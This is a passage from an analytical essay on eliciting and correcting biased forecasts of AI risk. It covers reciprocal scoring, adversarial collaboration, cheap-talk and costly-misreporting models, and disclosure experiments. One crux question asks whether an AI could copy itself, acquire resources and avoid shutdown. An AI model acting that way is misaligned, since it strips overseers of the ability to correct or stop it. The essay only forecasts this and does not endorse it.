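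In the first test, about 1,300 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and a third for prizes drawn at random. The numbers below are standardised errors, so lower numbers are more accurate.

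| What the prize depended on | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts and slightly worse on whole ranges. It did clearly better than offering no incentive. This is encouraging, but an hour's research could help participants answer these questions, and none of them had a stake in what anyone else concluded.

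For the second test, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated in summer 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams' rankings correlated at 0.83. Both ranked a three-week stay-at-home order highly, although several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, perhaps because governments applied looser ones.

The forecasters also agreed on death forecasts that turned out to be too low. Their combined median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The actual 2020 figure was at least within the range they thought plausible. Without knowing the outcomes, a reader could easily have taken the teams' close agreement about the policies as a sign that their death forecasts were reliable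 too.

### What everyone gets wrong together

Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 1%, but everyone on the panel has read the same books, believes it is 5%, and correctly predicts that the others believe 5% too. Pivoting leaves the estimate at 5%. Reciprocal scoring gives everyone the full prize for saying 5%, and would penalise anyone who worked out the true figure and reported it. The surprisingly popular answer can't correct the error either, because it can overturn a majority only when some members hold a different view.

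These methods also depend on people accurately predicting each other's estimates. In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run estimates of AI risk. If a panel's average estimate is 10%, and half its members correctly predict that average while the other half predict 14%, the average prediction is 12%. Pivoting then lowers the panel's estimate to 8%, only because half the members predicted too high a number.

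Small groups can exploit the rules too. Suppose 75 of 100 members honestly think today's safety methods would fail, and everyone predicts that 75% will say so. If 15 of those 75 secretly agree to vote no, "no" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 25% and becomes the surprisingly popular answer. Lab staff who wanted to play down a risk would need far fewer than a majority. Under reciprocal scoring, two friends on different teams can agree on a number. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

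Reciprocal scoring also discourages lab staff from using confidential information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so forecasters will score better if they take the article into account. But if an employee has seen a confidential safety test fail, the other team almost certainly hasn't heard about it. The employee will score best by forecasting as if the test had never happened, and the official will lose the evidence that was the reason for consulting lab staff.

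Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament has published its medians, participants in the next one can use them to predict what others will say. Their forecasts may then converge without anyone having learned anything. Even supporters of the method are cautious about its reach. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that the method would be extremely valuable even if the gains were modest and applied only to plans one to five years ahead.

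I think an official could use reciprocal scoring to get people to put more effort into a forecast about 2100. It would not show whether 3% or 0.38% was closer to the truth.

### Looking for evidence that arrives sooner

Another approach is to ask the two sides what they expect to see first, then check whether it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so their forecasts don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

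The median concerned participant began with a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median sceptic began with 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Some of that small convergence had nothing to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention after GPT-4's release. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

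Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

That is partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. They gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to the current one, so the absence of such a finding, which they thought far more likely, would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the crux look less useful than it is. A rise from 0.1% to 1% hardly narrows a gap of more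 than 20 points, but it is a tenfold increase in the sceptics' estimate and could matter a great deal to an official.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

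The two sides also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large mammals died out. No question resolving by 2030 is likely to settle which comparison is better.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters also forecast a smaller event that the official could check. They gave median probabilities of 62% and 70%, respectively, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Halving these medians gives roughly a one-in-three chance by then. The event would be good evidence about safeguards, but because the groups nearly agree on how likely it is, it would do little to show which of them is right about extinction.

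### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events and no reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that forecasters with a good record on elections or oil prices will be good at estimating this risk. They also argue that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with an expert's hunch.

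They also suspect that the estimates are too high. They think that AI research attracts believers and that people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting, in which case both groups' estimates would tend to be too high.

Karger's general answer to doubts about such forecasts is that policy debates already depend on them. Anyone who proposes or opposes a law against a risk is assuming something about how large the risk is. If they publish a number, others can at least see where they disagree. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, the two can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, let alone that they are likely to increase the risk, as the essay claims.

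Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is a judgement about which mistake is worse and doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts. An official who refuses to estimate the risk and leaves the rules unchanged has still acted as if the risk were too small to justify changing them.

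The official can avoid some of the dispute by reporting each group's forecast separately and checking whether the choice of group changes the decision. Averaging the tournament's two medians for extinction caused by AI gives 1.7%, or 1.1% if the averaging is done in log-odds, but neither figure matches either group's view.

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and an official values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is then worth $210 billion if the risk is 2.1%, as the superforecasters estimate, and $1.2 trillion if it is 12%, as the experts estimate. If the measure costs $50 billion, it is worthwhile on either forecast, and the official doesn't have to decide who is right. If it costs $500 billion, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, so the official has to side with one group and should say so.

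This calculation doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the risk itself, and with a loss this large, even a made-up 1% can justify very expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The official should start with any such measures, but a government that considers only those has in effect accepted the lowest risk estimate.

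## How advisers respond when they expect to be corrected

The corrections so far assume that advisers will keep answering as they did before, but an adviser who learns that their forecasts are being discounted may adjust them to compensate.

Suppose the official subtracts 20 percentage points from whatever lab staff say. An employee who believes the milestone has a 60% chance, and only wants the official to believe the same, has to say 80%. The discount has created the exaggeration it was meant to remove, and it looks justified because people who say 80% turn out to believe 60%. If a colleague says 60%, either because they haven't heard about the discount or because they refuse to exaggerate, the official adjusts their estimate to 40%.

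If the employee wants the official to act on 70%, the gap between that number and the employee's answer keeps growing. The employee says 90%, the official finds out and starts subtracting 30 points, and the employee then has to say 100%. The answer can't go any higher, so someone who believes 75% may give the same answer as someone who believes 95%.

How this ends depends on what the adviser loses by exaggerating. Economists began with the extreme case, in which the adviser loses nothing.

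### When exaggerating is free

Cheap talk is advice that the adviser can distort without penalty and the listener cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's can convey only which of several ranges contains the truth. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof without changing the result.

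In the standard example, lab staff know the right probability for the milestone, and the official thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The official wants to act on the right probability, but staff want the official to act on a number that is higher by b. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the number the official acts on and the number that side wants. Everyone knows b.

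Let b be 5 points, or 1/20. If the official believed exact figures, staff would add 5 points to the answer they knew, saying 45% when it was 40%. The official would work this out and start reading 45% as 40%. Staff would then raise their figures again, so no exact figure can keep its meaning.

Broad categories can keep their meaning even when staff want an official to act on a higher number than the true one. Suppose the official takes "low" to mean below 13.3%, "medium" to mean 13.3% to 46.7%, and "high" to mean anything higher, and acts on the midpoint of each range, which is 6.7%, 30% or 73.3%. Staff who know the answer is 40% would like the official to act on 45%. If they said "high", the official would act on a number 28 points above that, while "medium" leads to one only 15 points below it, so they truthfully say "medium".

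The cut points, 2/15 and 7/15, come from the people on the boundaries, who must be indifferent between two answers. Take a boundary at t, with a range of length m below it and one of length n above it. The official acts on t − m/2 after the lower answer and t + n/2 after the higher one, and the point halfway between these is t + (n − m)/4. Staff at the boundary want t + b, so they are indifferent only if

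n − m = 4b

Each range therefore has to be 20 points longer than the one below it. Three ranges of L, L + 20 and L + 40 points add up to 100 if L is 13.3. Four ranges would add up to 4L + 120, which is more than 100, so there can be at most three.

The table gives the most informative outcome for several biases. The typical miss is the square root of the official's average squared error.

| How much higher staff want the number | Most distinguishable answers | Cut points | Official's typical miss |
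|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 2%, 9%, 19%, 33%, 51%, 74% | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13%, 47% | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 30% | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | None | 29 points |

With a 5-point bias, a forecast of 70%, 72% or 90% from the lab staff would mean only "above 47%". This loss of detail causes larger errors than the bias itself. If the official let staff choose the number, it would always be 5 points too high, compared with a typical miss of 13 points otherwise. In practice, an official can rarely be sure that the bias is so small.

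The ranges are widest at the top because lab staff want a high number. Staff can therefore convey a low estimate fairly precisely but a high one only vaguely, so the official may learn more when staff admit what their models can't do. The pattern reverses for a sceptic who wants a low number, and the informative statements are concessions that something works.

It is also always possible that the advice conveys no information. If the official dismisses everything lab staff say as marketing, the staff have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the official is then right to ignore them. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, assume that people settle on the most informative outcome because both sides prefer it, but concede that they can't rule out the uninformative one.

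### How published studies change the advice

Jain and Roy ask what happens when a decision-maker commissions a public study before consulting the adviser. In their main case, a manufacturer shares a demand forecast within the firm and then asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager wants a bigger division, especially when demand is strong. Good news about demand therefore makes the manager's account of local conditions less believable, even though the forecast doesn't cover them.

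Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose lab staff want the official's number to be 2 points too high if investment in AI is about to slump and 26 points too high if it is about to boom, because an impressive forecast is worth more in a boom. A slump and a boom are equally likely, and neither the staff nor the official knows which is coming. If the official publishes a study that shows which it will be, staff can convey five levels in a slump and nothing in a boom. Without the study, both sides expect a bias of 14 points, and staff can convey two levels in either case. The official's average squared error about the milestone is 10% lower without the study.

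The official also learns about investment from the study, and that information may be worth more than the lost advice. Jain and Roy show that a decision-maker can sometimes get both the information and the advice by keeping the detailed data private and publishing a vaguer version. In their numerical tests, publishing a vaguer version was the best policy for about four in ten starting beliefs. The calculation is hard to use because the official must know how much the adviser's bias varies with the news. Still, the result is a reason to ask lab staff for their views before publishing anything that raises the value of a high answer.

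An adviser's answer can also depend on who else is listening. Tang and Ogaku (2025), in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, study speakers who care about their relationships with the people present. In their three-person version, adding a witness never increases the number of distinguishable messages and can reduce it. The same may apply to an employee who answers in front of an employer.

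### When exaggerating costs something

Cheap-talk models, which assume that advisers lose nothing by exaggerating, are too pessimistic for most advisers. Lab staff who exaggerate may feel uncomfortable, damage their standing with colleagues or, if someone later scores their forecasts, lose money. Even a small penalty is enough to change the models' result.

Put everything in log-odds, and suppose the official uses a simple rule:

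official's estimate = A + B × report

B is the weight the official gives the report, and A is a constant, negative if the official marks reports down. The adviser gains x, the stake, for every unit by which the official's estimate rises. Exaggerating by b costs c × b²/2, so small exaggerations are nearly free and large ones are expensive. A little more exaggeration brings in B × x per unit and costs c × b. The adviser stops where the two are equal:

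b = B × x / c

The lecture slides *Costly misreporting* (2025) work through the simplest version, using a company manager as the example. The listener knows x and c, so they can subtract the exaggeration exactly and lose no information. If x/c is 0.85 in log-odds, lab staff who believe 50% say 70%, and the official subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds of 70% to get back to 50%.

The staff gain nothing by exaggerating and still suffer its drawbacks, but any employee who stopped alone would do worse. If an employee honestly said 50%, the official would assume they believed 30%.

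The constant A does not appear in the formula for b, so staff who always want a higher number have no reason to exaggerate more when the official subtracts more. An extra unit of exaggeration still moves the official's estimate by the same amount, and staff stop where exaggerating further would hurt them more than it helps. The employee at the beginning, by contrast, had a target of 60% or 70% and inflated the answer until the official reached it. So the loop is a danger mainly with advisers who want the official to reach a particular number.

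*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception. An employee who thinks an outcome is 50% likely but tells an official 70% has lied, but the official has not been deceived if he expected the exaggeration and subtracted it. A company can also deceive an official without lying, by truthfully describing nine projects that its model completed and leaving out twenty that it didn't.

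### When the official doesn't know the stake

Officials rarely know how much each adviser has to gain. In the lecture *Reporting Bias*, Nguyen (2015) derives the consequences of this uncertainty using Fischer and Verrecchia's (2000) model of company earnings.

Suppose the official begins at even odds, with a variance of 1 in log-odds. Advisers know the right answer, c is 1, and their stakes have an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Reports now vary for two reasons. Differences in the truth contribute a variance of 1, and differences in exaggeration, which is B × x, contribute B². The best weight is the share of the variance that comes from the truth:

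B = 1 / (1 + B²)

The solution is B ≈ 0.68, so about 32% (1 − B) of the official's initial uncertainty remains after the report. With known stakes, none would remain.

An official who relied on an error record would approach that weight slowly. Starting with B = 1, the official collects reports in which exaggeration accounts for half the variance, and cuts the weight to 0.5. Advisers then gain less from exaggerating, so they exaggerate less, and the next record supports a weight of 0.8. The next two records support 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight gradually settles at 0.68. Each step needs a new set of resolved questions, and questions about AI could take years to resolve. Until the weight settles, each correction is based on how advisers responded to the previous one.

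When the official doesn't know the advisers' stakes, the correction penalizes honest advisers. In one example, three employees all believe the probability is 70%. The official corrects each report with the rule 0.68 × report − 0.47, where subtracting 0.47 allows for the average exaggeration.

| Employee's stake | What the employee says | What the official works with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 53% |
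| 1 (average) | 82% | 64% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% |

The official is behaving sensibly, but the honest employee barely moves the estimate from its starting point of 50%, while the employee with the largest stake moves it too far. The first row could describe a lab employee with no shares or a safety researcher whose job doesn't depend on the danger being real.

Making exaggeration more expensive helps a great deal.

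| Cost of exaggerating, c | Weight on the report, B | Exaggeration with an average stake | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 15% |

Learning more about the stakes also helps, but it makes the reports less honest. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains why this happens with company accounts. When investors know more about managers' incentives, prices respond more to the reports, so managers bias the reports more. In the example, if the official learned every stake, B would rise from 0.68 to 1. The average employee would then say 86% instead of 82%, and the official would correctly adjust this back to 70%. A rule on declaring interests should therefore be judged by whether the corrected forecasts become more accurate, not by whether the raw forecasts become more moderate.

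Independent evidence about the subject itself leads advisers to exaggerate less. An official who already has good benchmark results relies less on what staff say, so staff have less to gain from exaggerating.

Advisers may prefer to keep decision-makers uncertain. In *Forecasts from biased experts*, Powers (2005) analyses a game between a decision-maker and a biased expert, and finds that experts generally benefit from uncertainty about the game's parameters. He advises decision-makers to reduce that uncertainty, but admits that his analysis relies on both sides knowing a good deal about each other.

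Not every adviser benefits from being able to exaggerate. In Nguyen's derivation, this ability is worth B²(variance of the stake − square of its average)/2c to an adviser who doesn't yet know the stake. This is negative when the average stake is large compared with its spread. If everyone knows that lab staff want capability forecasts to be high, exaggerating has downsides for the staff and the official discounts it, so they would be better off if they couldn't exaggerate. The direction of bias is unclear for forecasts of danger, where critics accuse the same companies of both scaremongering and playing down the risk, so being able to exaggerate is more valuable. In the model, lab staff therefore have more reason to accept binding checks on their capability forecasts than on their risk estimates.

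### Exaggerating compared with what?

The calculation so far measures exaggeration as distance from the truth. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) instead considers advisers who find it hard to depart from something only they can see, such as the output of their own forecasting model. If a company's internal model gives 65%, an employee may find 65% easy to defend and 80% hard to defend, whether or not the model is accurate.

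Bertomeu finds that even a very small cost of this kind can, in theory, let the listener learn almost everything, whereas with no cost advisers return to the vague ranges of cheap talk. When the cost is small, advisers exaggerate so much that differences in what they know far outweigh the quirks of their models. The total cost to them can then be very large, so the result may be of little practical help.

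Forecasters who adhere strictly to a model pass its errors on to the listener. If a lab required its forecasters to report whatever the company's model produced, they would be less able to bias the forecast, but also less able to correct faults they could see. Such a rule would prevent corrections like Brendan Halstead's adjustment to his own model, which he thought was overconfident.

### Listeners who believe what they hear

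An official who corrects a forecast properly may not be the only person who hears it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an adviser who addresses a mixed audience. A share α of listeners believes the literal words, while the rest understand the exaggeration and undo it. The adviser can lie freely and wants the average reaction to be b above the truth, so the adviser exaggerates by b/α.

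Suppose lab staff think AI makes their engineers twice as fast and want legislators to believe, on average, that the factor is 2.5. If half the legislators are credulous, the staff say 3. The credulous half believe 3, the others work out that the staff really think it is 2, and the average is 2.5. If only a tenth are credulous, the staff say 7, and the average is still 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5.

The fewer credulous people there are, the more the adviser misleads each one, and the adviser gets the desired average either way. Kartik and colleagues use this to argue for rules that separate financial analysts from the bankers who profit from their recommendations, because credulous investors need such rules even though sophisticated ones don't. Similarly, an official could correct for the bias in a company's public forecasts and still have reason to worry about how those forecasts affect everyone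 else.

Taken literally, the second case is doubtful, because even a trusting legislator would probably balk at 7. But partial scepticism doesn't protect the audience if credulous listeners always discount the number by a fixed fraction, because the adviser gives a larger number to compensate. A limit on how large a number people will believe does stop the adviser from doing this.

Asking for a percentage limits what the official can learn, because answers cannot go above 100%. Kartik and colleagues note that when answers have an upper limit, advisers can fully reveal what they know only up to some point below it. In the setting of *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, advisers with high estimates bunch together on the highest answers. For example, everyone whose true estimate is 80% or more might say 99%. Asking for a quantity with no upper limit, such as how many times faster AI makes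 an engineer, leaves more room for answers to differ.

Low reports can be fairly honest. Kartik and colleagues analyze a case in which the listener is sophisticated, lying is costly and the quantity can't fall below zero. The adviser doesn't exaggerate at all when the true value is the lowest possible, and exaggerates more as the true value rises, approaching a fixed limit.

### Experts who want to look accurate

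Some advisers don't care what the official decides and only want people to think they are good at their job. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that such advisers generally don't tell the truth.

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert examines it, using a method that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and finds a warning sign. The chance of danger is now

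(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

The expert should report this, since the risk has doubled. But there is still a 79% chance that the model is safe, and if it is, people will conclude from the warning that the expert probably misread the evidence. The expert's reputation is more likely to benefit from claiming to have found nothing.

Letting the expert give a percentage instead of a verdict doesn't help. An expert who found nothing would say about 5%, so an expert who says 21% reveals having seen a warning sign. Under a proper scoring rule, 21% would be the best answer, but here the audience judges whether the expert saw the right thing. In this example, experts report honestly only if the prior chance of danger is between 30% and 70%.

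If three experts with independent evidence all found a warning sign, the chance of danger would be 59%. But if each of them kept quiet to protect their reputation, the official's estimate would stay at 10%, and the official might take their agreement as reassurance. Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem, because each one has the same incentive.

The direction of the bias can change if experts know how good they are. Better experts tend to hold more extreme views because they have better evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the audience expects experts to report their best overall estimate, those who know their own ability want to exaggerate that estimate to look well informed. A forecaster who is new to the field and unsure of their ability may therefore stay close to the consensus, while a confident one may move too far from it.

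Experts can also protect themselves by leaving out conditions. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares "do this" with "do this only if a certain condition holds". Conditional advice is more useful if the expert is competent, but its outcome is also evidence of whether they are. In one of his examples, the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, simple advice is right half the time, and conditional advice is right 60% of the time. If the conditional advice works, the advisee's belief that the expert is competent rises to 37.5%, and if it fails, the belief falls to about 6%. An expert who dislikes that risk gives the simple advice once reputation matters roughly three times as much as the decision. Such an expert might say "the model is safe to release" instead of "the model is safe to release if it can't run code without supervision".

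### Experts who don't want to look biased

Morris (1997) looks at an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but still has a reason to lie, because the decision-maker can't tell this adviser from a biased one who always pushes the same way. In Morris's example, a social scientist isn't racist, but their honest recommendation on one issue is the one that racists would also make. Giving it leads to a better decision now, but makes the policymaker listen to them less in future.

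Suppose an official thinks an adviser on AI is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who always says "dangerous". The chance of danger is 50%, and an honest adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time.

| Adviser says | Outcome | Chance that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 44% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 17% |
| Safe | Either | 100% |

The honest adviser's reputation falls from 50% to 44% even after a correct warning, because an alarmist always warns. Saying "safe" removes all suspicion that the adviser is an alarmist, even if that answer is wrong. If alarmists sometimes said "safe" to blend in, the effect would be weaker but in the same direction.

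Morris finds that an honest adviser can still tell the truth when the current decision is important enough compared with later ones, but conveys no information when it is unimportant enough. An honest expert might therefore speak up about an imminent catastrophe but, unfortunately, keep quiet about a series of minor warning signs, which are the ones the official could check.

The effect also depends on what the official suspects. Morris finds that when the official suspects an adviser of being honest but incompetent, rather than alarmist, good advisers hold back only very surprising findings. If the official suspects lab staff of exaggerating to sell their products, honest staff have a reason to understate a real jump in capability.

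A good reputation can be misleading too. Morris describes earlier models, by Sobel and by Benabou and Laroque, in which biased advisers sometimes tell the truth to build trust and sometimes lie to exploit it. Lab staff who care about the 2028 milestone could answer the official's dozen short-term test questions honestly, earn a larger weight, and then exaggerate in their milestone forecast. The official can make this harder by not telling them which question matters most.

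### Which way lab staff, safety researchers and sceptics will shade

These theories often predict opposite errors for the same people.

| Adviser and subject | If the adviser wants to move the decision | If the adviser fears looking biased |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff on capability | Too high | Too low, to avoid sounding like a salesperson |
| Lab staff on danger | Too low | Too high, to avoid sounding like a company spokesperson |
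| Safety researchers on danger | Too high | Too low, to avoid sounding alarmist |
| Sceptics on capability | Too low | Too high, to avoid sounding dismissive |

Advisers from any group who mainly want to look accurate will usually shift their statements towards what the audience already expects. Jacob Coxon claims that senior lab staff phrase their fears to "sound sensible". That fits this motive, but it would also fit a company that wanted to avoid regulation.

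Correcting for the wrong motive can be worse than making no correction. Suppose a safety researcher believes the risk of a catastrophe is 10% but says 5% to avoid sounding alarmist. If an official assumes that safety researchers exaggerate and halves their numbers, the official ends up with 2.5%. Comparing signed answers with anonymous ones won't reliably show which motive researchers have. If the anonymous answers are higher, people may feel freer to say what they fear, or they may be exaggerating because nobody can hold them accountable.

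The assumption of a single stake fits lab staff poorly. A forecast that the next model will be excellent at hacking may attract investors and alarm regulators. An employee with shares might gain from the investors' interest and lose from the regulators' alarm, and the official can't easily tell which matters more. In the costly-misreporting model, the official would treat the employee's stake as having a small average and a wide spread, and the wide spread lowers the best weight to put on the report.

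The models also assume the official knows a great deal. In the cheap-talk example, both sides know the bias to the percentage point. In the model with uncertain stakes, the official still knows the average and spread of the stakes and the penalty for exaggerating. Real officials know none of these, so the 0.68 illustrates the mechanism and isn't a weight anyone should use.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that advisers are this calculating. A lab engineer who fills in a survey between meetings is unlikely to work out how the official will adjust the answer, and many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them. Laboratory tests can show how far people behave as these theories predict. However, Kartik and colleagues point out that an adviser has enough reason to distort the answer if they believe, even wrongly, that the listener might be credulous.

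An official who treats sincere lab staff as strategic may teach them that their forecasts won't count unless inflated. Larger corrections make this more likely. After allowing for correlated errors, the lab staff's record justified lowering their 70% forecast by only about two points, and hardly anyone would inflate a forecast to get two points back. A 20-point discount based on suspicion alone gives them a much stronger reason to inflate.

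## What experiments and practice show about correction and disclosure

Researchers have tested some of these predictions in experiments where participants earn money by misleading each other. Most of the experiments study disclosure, or telling the listener what the adviser stands to gain. Disclosure is similar to announcing that the advice will be discounted, because an adviser whose stake is public can expect the listener to trust the advice less.

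### Jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail. The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. The rest were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew the range of values and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

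Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In some sessions, a note in bold type told the estimator that the adviser gained from high guesses. Advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far each adviser exaggerated.

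| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
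| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators guessed $3.35 below the suggestion without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure. The extra $2.67 discount was too small to offset the higher suggestions, and it could have been due to chance. Disclosure clearly increased the estimators' errors. Estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

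The table shows that the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, since the jars were worth $18.16 on average. Students tended to undervalue the jars, and the advisers' exaggeration happened to cancel this out. An official who averaged all the guesses would therefore, by luck, have done better with disclosure than without it. Individual guesses were still worse with disclosure, probably because estimators differed in how much they subtracted from the advice.

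Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. One is that advisers strategically inflate their suggestions to offset the discount they expect. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In the costly-misreporting model, moral licensing is a fall in c, the cost of exaggerating. Average exaggeration rose from $3.32 to $7.10, so if nothing else in the model changed, c must have fallen by more than half. This is a problem for an official because, in the model, advisers exaggerate more when they feel less guilty, but not merely because their advice is discounted more.

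### House prices

Coins are hard to value, and in the coin task each estimator could get a different adviser every round. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used a more realistic task, estimating what houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Cain reports a version with 261 people and four houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers also saw tax valuations and the prices of similar houses.

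| Average | Stake hidden | Stake disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's guess | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The houses had sold for $190,384 on average, so suggestions made with disclosure were about $65,000 too high. Roughly $13,500 of that was honest misjudgement, because the advisers' private estimates were too high by that amount, and the other $51,500 was deliberate. An official who sees only the suggestions can't tell how much of the error is deliberate.

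This time estimators discounted significantly more when they knew about the stake, but still not enough. With disclosure, their guesses were higher, though not significantly, and they earned over a third less.

A correction fitted while advisers' stakes were hidden is too small once the stakes are disclosed. Suppose an official had learned from the hidden-stake sessions that advisers add $31,351 to what they believe. Subtracting that amount from the average suggestion after disclosure gives about $224,000, which is $20,000 above what the advisers believed. Even so, $224,000 is slightly closer to the true average than the $229,605 that estimators reached using their own judgment.

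*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a follow-up in which many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, while a smaller group toned it down because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire. A correction for the average bias is too small for the first group and too large for the second. In another follow-up, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, which supports the moral-licensing explanation.

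### Why other experiments disagree

In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the main house-price study by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when their stake was disclosed. She found little or no evidence that disclosure made advisees guess higher, discount the advice more or become less accurate, though advisees earned less with disclosure across the two studies combined. The effect on advisers seems better supported than the effect on advisees.

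*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which even the first effect did not appear. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers expected no drastic reaction from listeners, and they found deception no more acceptable after disclosure than before it.

Disclosure has reduced bias in some experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three examples, including one by Koch and Schmidt, in which listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and one by Church and Kuang, in which listeners could punish bad advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their profession, so it lowers bias where the norm is to put clients first and raises it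 where the norm is to look after oneself.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value. When an adviser suggested a number outside the range, feedback after the round often exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the listener asked for one. Cain and colleagues used wide ranges, so advisers could exaggerate and still claim to have made an honest mistake. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the distinction is useful.

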